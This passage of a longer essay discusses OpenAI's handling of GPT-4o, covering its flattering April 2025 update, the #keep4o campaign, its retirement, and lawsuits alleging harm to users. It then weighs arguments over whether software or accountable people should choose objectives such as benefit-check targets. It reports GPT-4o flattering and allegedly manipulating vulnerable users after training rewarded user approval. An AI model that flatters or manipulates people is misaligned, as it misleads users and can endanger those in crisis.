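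*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 posts that used the hashtag #keep4o during nine days that August. About 13% described relying on the model for work or other practical tasks, and 27% described an emotional attachment to it. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were more likely than others to make demands about users' rights (28% against 15%), but not clearly more likely to express grief or betrayal. The posts came from only 381 accounts and were all in English, so they show what protesters argued but not how many users agreed.

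People decided both to remove GPT-4o and to restore it, and OpenAI did not cite a usage figure for either decision. It later said it had listened to a subset of paying users, who wanted more time to adapt and preferred the model's warmth. OpenAI had been wrong to rely on users' approval in April, but giving people time to adjust in August did not repeat that mistake, because a company can respect users' attachment to a model without training the next one to produce more of it.

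Safety was a reason not to keep GPT-4o for long. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

According to VentureBeat, an OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon argued that GPT-4o was so good at catering to people's preferences that the campaign to save it was itself evidence of a problem. This argument is too broad, because it would make any praise from users a reason to withdraw a model. But the campaign was not proof that GPT-4o was safe either, since people harmed by the model had little reason to join.

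OpenAI also began to limit GPT-4o while subscribers could still select it. Wu (2026) notes in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that in September 2025 Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. People set this policy, but software decided when it applied.

### The 0.1% figure

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models offered the warmth and creative help people had asked for. Developers who used the chat version had received about three months' notice, while ordinary subscribers received 15 days. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business customers could use it in Custom GPTs for seven more weeks.

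The 0.1% figure partly reflects OpenAI's earlier decisions. By then, only people who paid at least $20 a month could use GPT-4o, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose the model. That is still a small minority, but it could amount to hundreds of thousands of people, according to To Vima.

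OpenAI officials also said in internal meetings that they were retiring GPT-4o partly because they found its potential for harm difficult to contain, according to people with knowledge of the decision who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI's announcement does not mention this. Most likely, people decided for several reasons and presented low use as one of the main ones. A rise in use to 1% might have kept the model available if low use had been decisive, but would have made retirement more urgent if safety had been.

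Users gave several reasons for keeping GPT-4o beyond a dislike of change. Wu collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and classified them with GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could count in two categories. The average account wrote about ten posts, so a committed group produced much of this material.

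More than 20,000 people signed petitions about the retirement, and some users believed their lives depended on the model. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Wall Street Journal that it had talked him out of a suicide attempt and helped him repair his relationship with his parents. Such accounts are a good reason to plan a withdrawal carefully, but they cannot show how the model affected users overall.

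Reports of harm are similarly limited because they don't show whether GPT-4o was more dangerous than other models. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. The Human Line Project, a support group, has compiled 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots and says that most involved GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, so it would account for many of the cases even if it were no more dangerous. A fair comparison would need crisis rates among similar people using different models.

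### Lawsuits and missing records

Seven lawsuits filed in California in November 2025 allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative (Fortune, 2025). Four of the people named as victims had died by suicide. A court has since grouped many of the claims about ChatGPT under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI has called the situations heartbreaking and says it continues to improve how ChatGPT recognises and responds to distress.

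*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes related claims in suits that eight state attorneys general filed in October 2026. The states treat the sycophancy of some OpenAI models as evidence that the company was manipulating users to increase engagement. This claim goes further than the public record of the April launch, which shows that OpenAI valued daily use and trusted a test that rewarded it, but does not show that anyone wanted the model to flatter users. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reported on 1 December 2026 that the families were still pursuing their cases.

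Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from OpenAI or its employees. Reporting by the Times and the Wall Street Journal provides a partial check, but some of the employees who spoke to the Times had the company's approval and others spoke anonymously. OpenAI has not published the weights of its reward signals, the full A/B results or the testers' written comments. Without them, outsiders cannot calculate how much the thumbs signal contributed to the flattery, or find out whether the people who approved HH considered launching another version.

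Some of these records may still become public. *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general* (Moon, 2026) reported in June that a coalition of states had asked OpenAI for documents about its activities. Messages from the days before 24 April 2025 would be especially useful because they could show whether the people who followed the metrics knew that their testers were worried about flattery.

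## Arguments for and against automating these choices

OpenAI released a flattering version of GPT-4o because users liked it in an A/B test, although some expert testers had doubts. A supporter of automation could say that the company needed a better test rather than more human judgment. An opponent could say that no test entitles a company to decide how a chatbot treats its users. Both replies draw on more general arguments about who should choose a system's data and objectives and decide when to withdraw it. Writing these arguments out as premises makes their weak points easier to find.

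### The argument from origin

Some people think that software can never really take these choices over, because a person always stands at the start of the chain:

1. Software that chooses between options applies some criterion.
2. Every such criterion came from people.
3. Whoever supplied the criterion controls the choices that follow from it.
4. Therefore people control every automated choice.

Burck (1964) wrote in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?* that a computer's conclusions follow logically from the data and program it receives.

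Software needs a criterion to make a choice, unless it picks at random. Suppose the city asks an agent to decide whether a model should predict the chance of an error or the amount overpaid. The agent could train a model on each target and count the errors each one finds, but that would favour the first target. Comparing the money recovered would favour the second. The agent needs another measure to choose between counting errors and counting money.

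This regress of objectives has to stop somewhere. It may stop at a person who says what matters, or at a habit that the agent acquired in training. A company can also end up using a metric to judge corrections to that same metric, as when Facebook assessed corrections to its ranking formula by their effect on "meaningful social interactions". At YouTube, people stop the regress. Wang and colleagues let agents write the reward, but give them the top-level metrics in their instructions.

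The claim that every criterion came from people is true only in a loose sense. Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, describes an early draughts program that scored board positions with a formula. Its programmer, A. L. Samuel, chose the goal and supplied a stock of features, but the program adjusted the formula's weights itself by playing many games, and it eventually beat a champion. Wiener, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, had already warned that learning machines may develop strategies their programmers did not foresee.

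Samuel at least meant the program to win, but a criterion that software learns from behaviour may match nobody's intention. For example, ChatGPT users who clicked the thumbs-up button helped make the model flatter people without choosing that outcome. An inherited metric, such as the medical costs that health algorithms conventionally predict, may rest on a decision someone made long ago for another purpose.

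Supplying a criterion does not guarantee control over its use either. Moor considers the objection that computers never decide anything because people merely use them to decide. He replies that voters use a president to make decisions, and the president still makes them. Similarly, if the city authorised an agent to set *w*, the penalty for delaying a correct payment, the agent would decide the value even though the city had chosen to delegate that decision. The executive would keep control only if she could find out what the agent had chosen and change it.

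The argument from origin is still a good answer to anyone who excuses a bad outcome by saying "the algorithm decided", but it does not show that anyone is in control today. Moor himself concludes that computers should never decide our basic goals and values, or the priorities among them, because we have no further goals by which to judge such a decision. He would not need this rule if people kept control of goals automatically.

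Moor thinks his rule would restrict computers very little, since people rarely change their basic goals. He is probably too optimistic about priorities among those goals. Even if everyone in the city has agreed for a century that public money and family welfare both matter, whoever sets *w* must still decide how much of one to give up for the other.

### The argument from performance

The main argument for automation is about results:

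1. We can tell whether software or a person makes a given choice better.
2. For many choices, software does better.
3. Whoever chooses better should choose.
4. Therefore software should make those choices.

Psychologists have compared expert judgment with formulas since the 1920s. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed studies of clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs facts about a person in her head, and statistical prediction, in which a formula or table combines them. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that the formula did at least as well as the experts in all of the roughly 20 studies available in 1954, after a correction to one of them.

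In the earliest study, from Illinois in 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored 3,000 parolees by counting how many of 21 facts about each, such as age and previous offences, were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

Grove and Meehl describe a later analysis of 136 studies of health and human behaviour that compared predictions by formula with predictions by experts. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the experts were in eight, and they were about equal in the other 64. A clear difference meant, for example, 60% correct predictions against 50%. In most of the studies the experts had all the information used in the formula and more, and their experience made little or no difference. *Clinical versus mechanical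 prediction*, the full report of this analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, puts the formula's average advantage at about 10%.

Some newer studies find a smaller gap between formulas and experts. In *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial*, a model was right in 67% of cases about whether patients would stop injuring themselves, and clinicians were right in 63%, a difference that could be due to chance. In *Accuracy of individual and combined risk-scale items in the prediction of repetition*, combined questions from standard risk questionnaires predicted repeated self-harm no better than patients' or clinicians' own assessments. An organisation therefore has to test its particular formula. But when the outcome is clear and the facts are on file, experts are usually wrong to trust their own judgment over a tested formula.

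Moor imagines computers that drive much more safely than people. He thinks there would be a strong moral case for preventing passengers from overriding the computer if accidents rose sharply whenever they took over. That seems right for a single journey, but it doesn't settle who may take the cars off the road.

All this research compares predictions of an outcome that somebody had already chosen. Burgess's count could help a parole board predict who would reoffend, but not decide how many safe prisoners it should keep locked up to prevent one crime. Moor distinguishes decisions with clear standards, such as which horse to back, from decisions with fuzzy standards, such as which career to pursue. A long record of winners is enough to prove that someone can pick horses, but to judge a career decision we have to examine the reasons for it.

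Software can also give reasons. Moor's example is MYCIN, a 1970s program that recommended antibiotics and could explain its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. However, where experts disagree about the right treatment, such a score measures agreement with the experts who did the evaluation.

Choosing an objective is harder still to score. Imagine that an agent and a group of caseworkers each pick a target for the city's model, and that each resulting model selects 1,000 claims for review:

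| | Agent's target | Caseworkers' target |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 300 | 240 |
| Money recovered | €180,000 | €130,000 |
| Underpaid families found | 20 | 90 |

The agent chose better if the checks are meant to find errors or recover money, but the caseworkers chose better if the checks are meant to get the right amount to people in need. We can't compare their choices without first deciding what the checks are for, which is what the agent and the caseworkers were supposed to work out. This problem doesn't arise when one option is at least as good as the others on every measure anyone cares about. YouTube's agents found such an option when they improved both metrics engineers had been trying to raise.

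Even when people agree on the objective, a more accurate prediction may not produce a better result. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) studies AI buyers in a simulated market with two sellers. Buyers benefit from accurately predicting a contract's cost, but their welfare also depends on which contract they choose and what prices the sellers offer. The paper therefore treats the prediction target, the decision rule and the market's response as separate things to specify. The city would likewise have to consider how claimants might change what they report once they knew which information the model used.

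### Prediction and judgment

Economists have a way to separate the part of a decision that the clinical studies tested from the part that they took for granted. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, start from the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, in which a person picks the action *x* with the highest expected value of

*u*(*x*, *θ*),

where *θ* is the unknown state of the world and *u* is the payoff from taking that action in that state. Prediction means estimating how likely each state is. Judgment means working out the payoffs, which takes time and effort.

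One example is a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment. Suppose its model estimates a 5% chance of fraud, and the bank earns €2 from an honest payment and loses €200 on a fraudulent one. Approving the payment is worth 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 200 = −€8.10 on average. Refusing a fraudulent payment loses the bank nothing, but refusing an honest one annoys the customer. If the bank counts that annoyance as a €5 loss, refusal is worth −0.95 × 5 = −€4.75 on average, so the bank should refuse. If it counts the annoyance as a €20 loss, refusal is worth −€19 and the bank should approve. The bank could not get this figure from a better fraud model.

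Agrawal and colleagues expect judgment to move into software gradually. When a situation comes up often, people learn the best response and can program it. Software can also handle situations that no model can tell apart, because the best anyone can do is apply a safe default. People are most useful when a model can recognise a situation but it is too rare for anyone to have worked out a rule. As people judge more of these cases, others can study their judgments and turn them into rules.

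In the city, caseworkers might release the payment every time an employer has reported a bonus late. After 200 such cases, a programmer could write this into the software as a rule, which would repeat the caseworkers' judgment without the wait. But if rents rose sharply and late payments became more harmful, someone would still have to notice that the rule didn't account for the change.

The paper assumes that only people can exercise judgment. In 2019 Agrawal and colleagues defended this assumption by arguing that AI could not discover people's payoffs except through simple experiments in closed settings. The assumption now looks too strong, because software can estimate preferences from ratings and language models can propose a value for *w* and give reasons for it. However, people may not endorse the payoffs that software infers from their behaviour, as the thumbs signal at OpenAI illustrates.

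One of the three economists has since asked where in a system people's preferences should go. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, compares two designs. A developer can build the costs of different mistakes into training, or can train the model to give honest probabilities and apply the costs afterwards. With honest probabilities, the city should review a claim when the chance of an error is at least

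*τ* = cost of a needless review / (cost of a needless review + cost of a missed error).

If a needless review costs €100 and a missed error €300, *τ* is 25%. If the council later decides that a needless review is as bad as a missed error, *τ* becomes 50%, and staff need to change only one number.

Building the original costs into training can make that change impossible. Developers usually add controls that keep a model simple, and these tend to pull its scores together. A claim with a 30% chance of an error and one with a 60% chance might end up with nearly the same score, so no threshold can separate them. Gans proves that, under certain conditions, keeping preferences out of training is at least as good for any later use of the predictions as building them in. One condition is that building them in makes extra information less valuable during training, but he shows that this can fail for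 common ways of weighting mistakes.

His result also assumes that people will apply the right threshold. If they lack the time or attention to use probabilities well, building the preferences in can be better. Keeping the threshold separate also lets a council see it and vote on it, which is an advantage for a contested matter such as benefit checks. A separate threshold does not help with the choice of target, such as whether to look for underpaid families at all.

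### The argument from authority

Opponents of automation need not claim that people choose better. They can argue about who has the right to choose:

1. Some systems bind people who cannot avoid them.
2. A choice that binds people in this way is legitimate only if a person or body that must answer for it made it.
3. Software cannot answer for a choice.
4. Therefore software should not make such choices.

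Some systems are easier to avoid than others. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) point out that a jobseeker can usually apply to several employers, whereas a single authority decides whether to detain a defendant before trial. They hold courts to a higher standard than travel agencies that predict who wants a holiday. The argument is therefore strongest for governments and monopolies, and much weaker for an online shop.

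Software can give reasons, but it cannot resign, pay compensation or lose an election. Its owner can, so a supporter of automation might argue that the owner's liability is enough. Liability gives the owner a reason to avoid harm, but it gives claimants no say over *w* beforehand. A company could also make a choice it had no right to make and be fully insured against the consequences.

Rahwan calls his answer "society in the loop", which he defines as a human in the loop plus a social contract. Society has to agree on how to trade one value against another, such as security against privacy, and on who benefits and who bears the burdens. For example, a self-driving car can protect its passengers by putting pedestrians at greater risk, and better engineering alone will not determine the right balance. Speed limits involve a similar trade-off. Regulators could prevent every road accident by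 setting the limit at zero, but they accept some danger so that people can travel.

He suggests using surveys, voting methods and independent auditors to involve the public. His team's survey on self-driving cars had collected more than 30 million decisions by 2017. Surveys can show what people want, but they do not make anyone accountable. Facebook, for example, remained free to set its own weights after surveying its users.

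Rahwan also discusses the journalist Walter Lippmann's warning that public opinion "does not reason, investigate, invent, persuade, bargain or settle". Rahwan accepts that nobody can be well informed about every policy, but thinks the public has another role, shaping the values by which it judges experts. On this view, residents need not understand how the city trains its model, but the measure of the model's success should reflect what they think benefit checks are for.

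Wang, Kapoor and colleagues argue against what they call predictive optimisation, the narrower practice of using machine learning to predict a person's future and basing a decision about that person on the prediction. They illustrate it with an imaginary state that licenses teenage drivers by predicted accident risk instead of age. Wealth and neighbourhood predict accidents, so some families move house to improve their children's scores. Parents can no longer plan when to buy a car, and a teenager who fails cannot tell what to change.

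They found 47 real applications in 387 documents, according to Wang, Kapoor and colleagues' own summary, and examined eight of them, including tools for bail, hiring and child protection. They looked for seven flaws:

- An accurate prediction may lead to a bad decision.
- The target may not match the goal.
- The training data may not match the people whom the system judges.
- Life outcomes may be too hard to predict.
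- Accuracy may differ between groups.
- People may have no real way to contest a decision.
- People may change their behaviour to suit the system.

"Against Predictive Optimization" reports concrete or partial evidence of a problem in all 56 combinations of flaw and application. One bail tool was trained on cases from across the United States, but violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common in some places that used it, so courts there detained too many people. A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have improved patients' chances of a transplant if their kidneys failed at a younger age, which would have discouraged them from looking after their health.

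Much of this evidence is partial, and the researchers chose the eight cases for their importance. The critique by Wang, Kapoor and colleagues is also less about who has the authority to choose objectives than it first appears. They adopt no theory of legitimacy and ask only that a system achieve the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its developers promise. A system that did so would pass their minimum test whoever had chosen its objective. In their 2023 draft they called predictive optimisation "presumptively illegitimate", while in the abstract of the version published in 2024 they say it fails "on its own terms".

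The best proposal in *Against Predictive Optimization* is to make developers and agencies answer 27 questions before using a predictive decision system, so that campaigners would not bear the burden of proving harm afterwards. The same four researchers also contributed to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, which recommends early discussion with the people affected. An agency could follow both recommendations and still use a model.

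### Are human choosers any more accountable?

The obvious objection to the argument from authority is that people often fail to meet the standard it sets. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues take this objection seriously. Officials who write benefit rules seldom state their goals precisely or check whether the rules achieve them, and an interest group may get its favoured category added. Individual judgment is inconsistent, and a judge may not be able to say how much weight she gave to a defendant's age. In Australia, the people who chose income averaging for the Robodebt scheme avoided answering for it for years.

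Software can make a choice easier to challenge. Anyone who can read a reward function can see that it values a delayed payment at €100, whereas the value a caseworker has in mind is hidden. An automated search can also record every option it tried. These advantages depend on publication, and companies rarely publish their formulas. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues also worry that writing one precise definition of fairness into a system ends a discussion that officials would otherwise continue as they decided cases.

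This reply refutes the view that a human signature makes a choice legitimate, but it does not show that software would be an adequate substitute. When a government automates a choice because its officials were unaccountable, the same officials usually pick the software and its goal. A log of an agent's experiments might have been a better record of events, but nobody can hold a log responsible, whereas the Australian inquiry could at least question officials about what they had known and publish findings against them.

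The argument from authority is also compatible with more automation than its conclusion suggests. A council could ask an agent for five targets with the likely effects of each, debate them and adopt one. The council's choice could still be decisive, no matter who or what drew up the list.

A city also doesn't always have to give up accuracy to get a rule that its council can debate. Burgess's count of 21 facts would fit on a page. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues cite research in which well-designed formulas that people can work out by hand were about as accurate as machine learning on a range of tasks. They also suggest partial lotteries, in which everyone who meets a minimum standard has an equal chance. When such methods work nearly as well, a city has little reason to accept a model that nobody can explain to the people it affects.

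### The argument from limited attention

A compromise would divide the work by importance:

1. People can think carefully about only a few choices.
2. If they try to make every choice, they will end up rubber-stamping most of them.
3. A few system-level choices matter much more than the rest, and people can tell in advance which they are.
4. Therefore people should keep those few and delegate the others.

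Limited time for review is a persuasive reason to automate most of these choices. YouTube's agents run about 100 experiments a week, or 5,200 a year. A committee with 40 hours a year to review them would have about 28 seconds for each. If it kept only four choices and automated the rest, it would have ten hours for each of the four, enough to hear from people who disagreed.

It is much less certain that people can recognise the important choices in advance. Facebook's decision to give every emoji five times the weight of a like and CarCorp's credit score of 500 must both have looked like details. One remedy is to define a choice's importance by its effects. The city could let an agent adjust the model freely but require a council vote on any change that would replace more than 50 of the 1,000 households due for review. This would catch large changes, but it would miss a long series of small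 ones unless the city also compared each version with the last one the council approved.

Software could help decide what deserves a person's attention. Jev is a model that TypeSafe AI sells for quick decisions, such as whether a document meets a criterion. In *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, Hill (2026) considers what may happen if machine evaluation becomes very cheap. A firm that used to check 10% of its transactions might check them all, though Hill treats this as a hypothesis. He distinguishes evaluating something against a criterion from judging whether the criterion is right and from authorising action.

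Many inexpensive checks may offer less protection than their number suggests. Hill cites a study in which nine language models acting as judges provided about as much information as two independent votes. If the judges all apply the same flawed criterion, adding more will only repeat the mistake. Hill also points out that thresholds can change who decides in practice. Suppose software settles every claim with a confidence score of at least 80% and sends the rest to staff. Whoever set that threshold decided which families' claims a person reviews, so setting it should be one of the few choices left to people.

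A more serious objection is that people who delegate nearly everything may lose the knowledge they need for the choices they keep. Reviewers can lose skill when software does their work, and an executive who sets an objective once a year gets even less practice. CarCorp's staff only learned what their data could support by trying to use them. A council that never sees a claim file may not think to ask whether "overpaid" includes honest mistakes.

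The clinical studies partly weaken this objection, because if experience barely improves experts' predictions, people may not lose much by handing prediction over. But those studies did not test whether experience helps someone notice a missing category or a badly chosen target, and it seems more likely to help there. The city could preserve this knowledge by having a small team read a random sample of files each year. The team would also be useful if the city ever had to withdraw the model.

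Moor thought that people who delegate a decision to a computer have a continuing duty to ask how its competence has been demonstrated and why using it serves their values better than a human decision-maker would. He expected economic pressure to discourage these questions. A city that had dismissed its caseworkers to pay for the software would have a strong reason to avoid such questions.

### What would change people's minds

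Most people on both sides accept that software can search through more options than a person can, and that someone has to set the first objective. They disagree about how much is lost when people stop choosing the objective themselves. An organisation could measure part of this by showing informed panels several targets, including the one its agent picked, without saying which one that was. Opponents would have less reason to insist on a human choice if the panels nearly always picked the agent's target. If they often picked another, it would be hard to keep claiming that people remain in control because they supplied the original criterion.

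People also disagree about whether software can learn what people value. To test this, researchers could estimate a value of *w* from people's past behaviour, ask separate groups to each settle on one after a few days of discussion, and return a year later to see which value people preferred after living with the results. If people kept rejecting the estimate, the case for automation would be weaker. The case against it would be weaker if the discussion groups could not agree with one another, or if their choices depended mostly on who chaired the meeting.

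Supporters of the compromise need evidence that they can identify which choices people should keep making. They could give reviewers the original plans for systems that later caused harm, without revealing the outcome, and ask them to mark the important choices. If reviewers regularly missed the choice that led to the harm, delegation would need much tighter limits. An organisation could test the worry about fading knowledge by randomly assigning some teams to work without agents for part of the year, then comparing how many faults the two groups found in a proposed objective.

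Results alone will not settle who should make these choices. Some people want accountable bodies to choose because they expect fewer disasters. They should change their minds if agencies that put objectives to a public vote made as many mistakes as agencies that did not, and corrected them as slowly. Others think claimants are owed a say in how the city weighs their hardship, even if the outcome is no better. Better predictions would not change their view, but it might matter to them if claimants who understood the alternatives and were free to refuse chose to let software set *w*.
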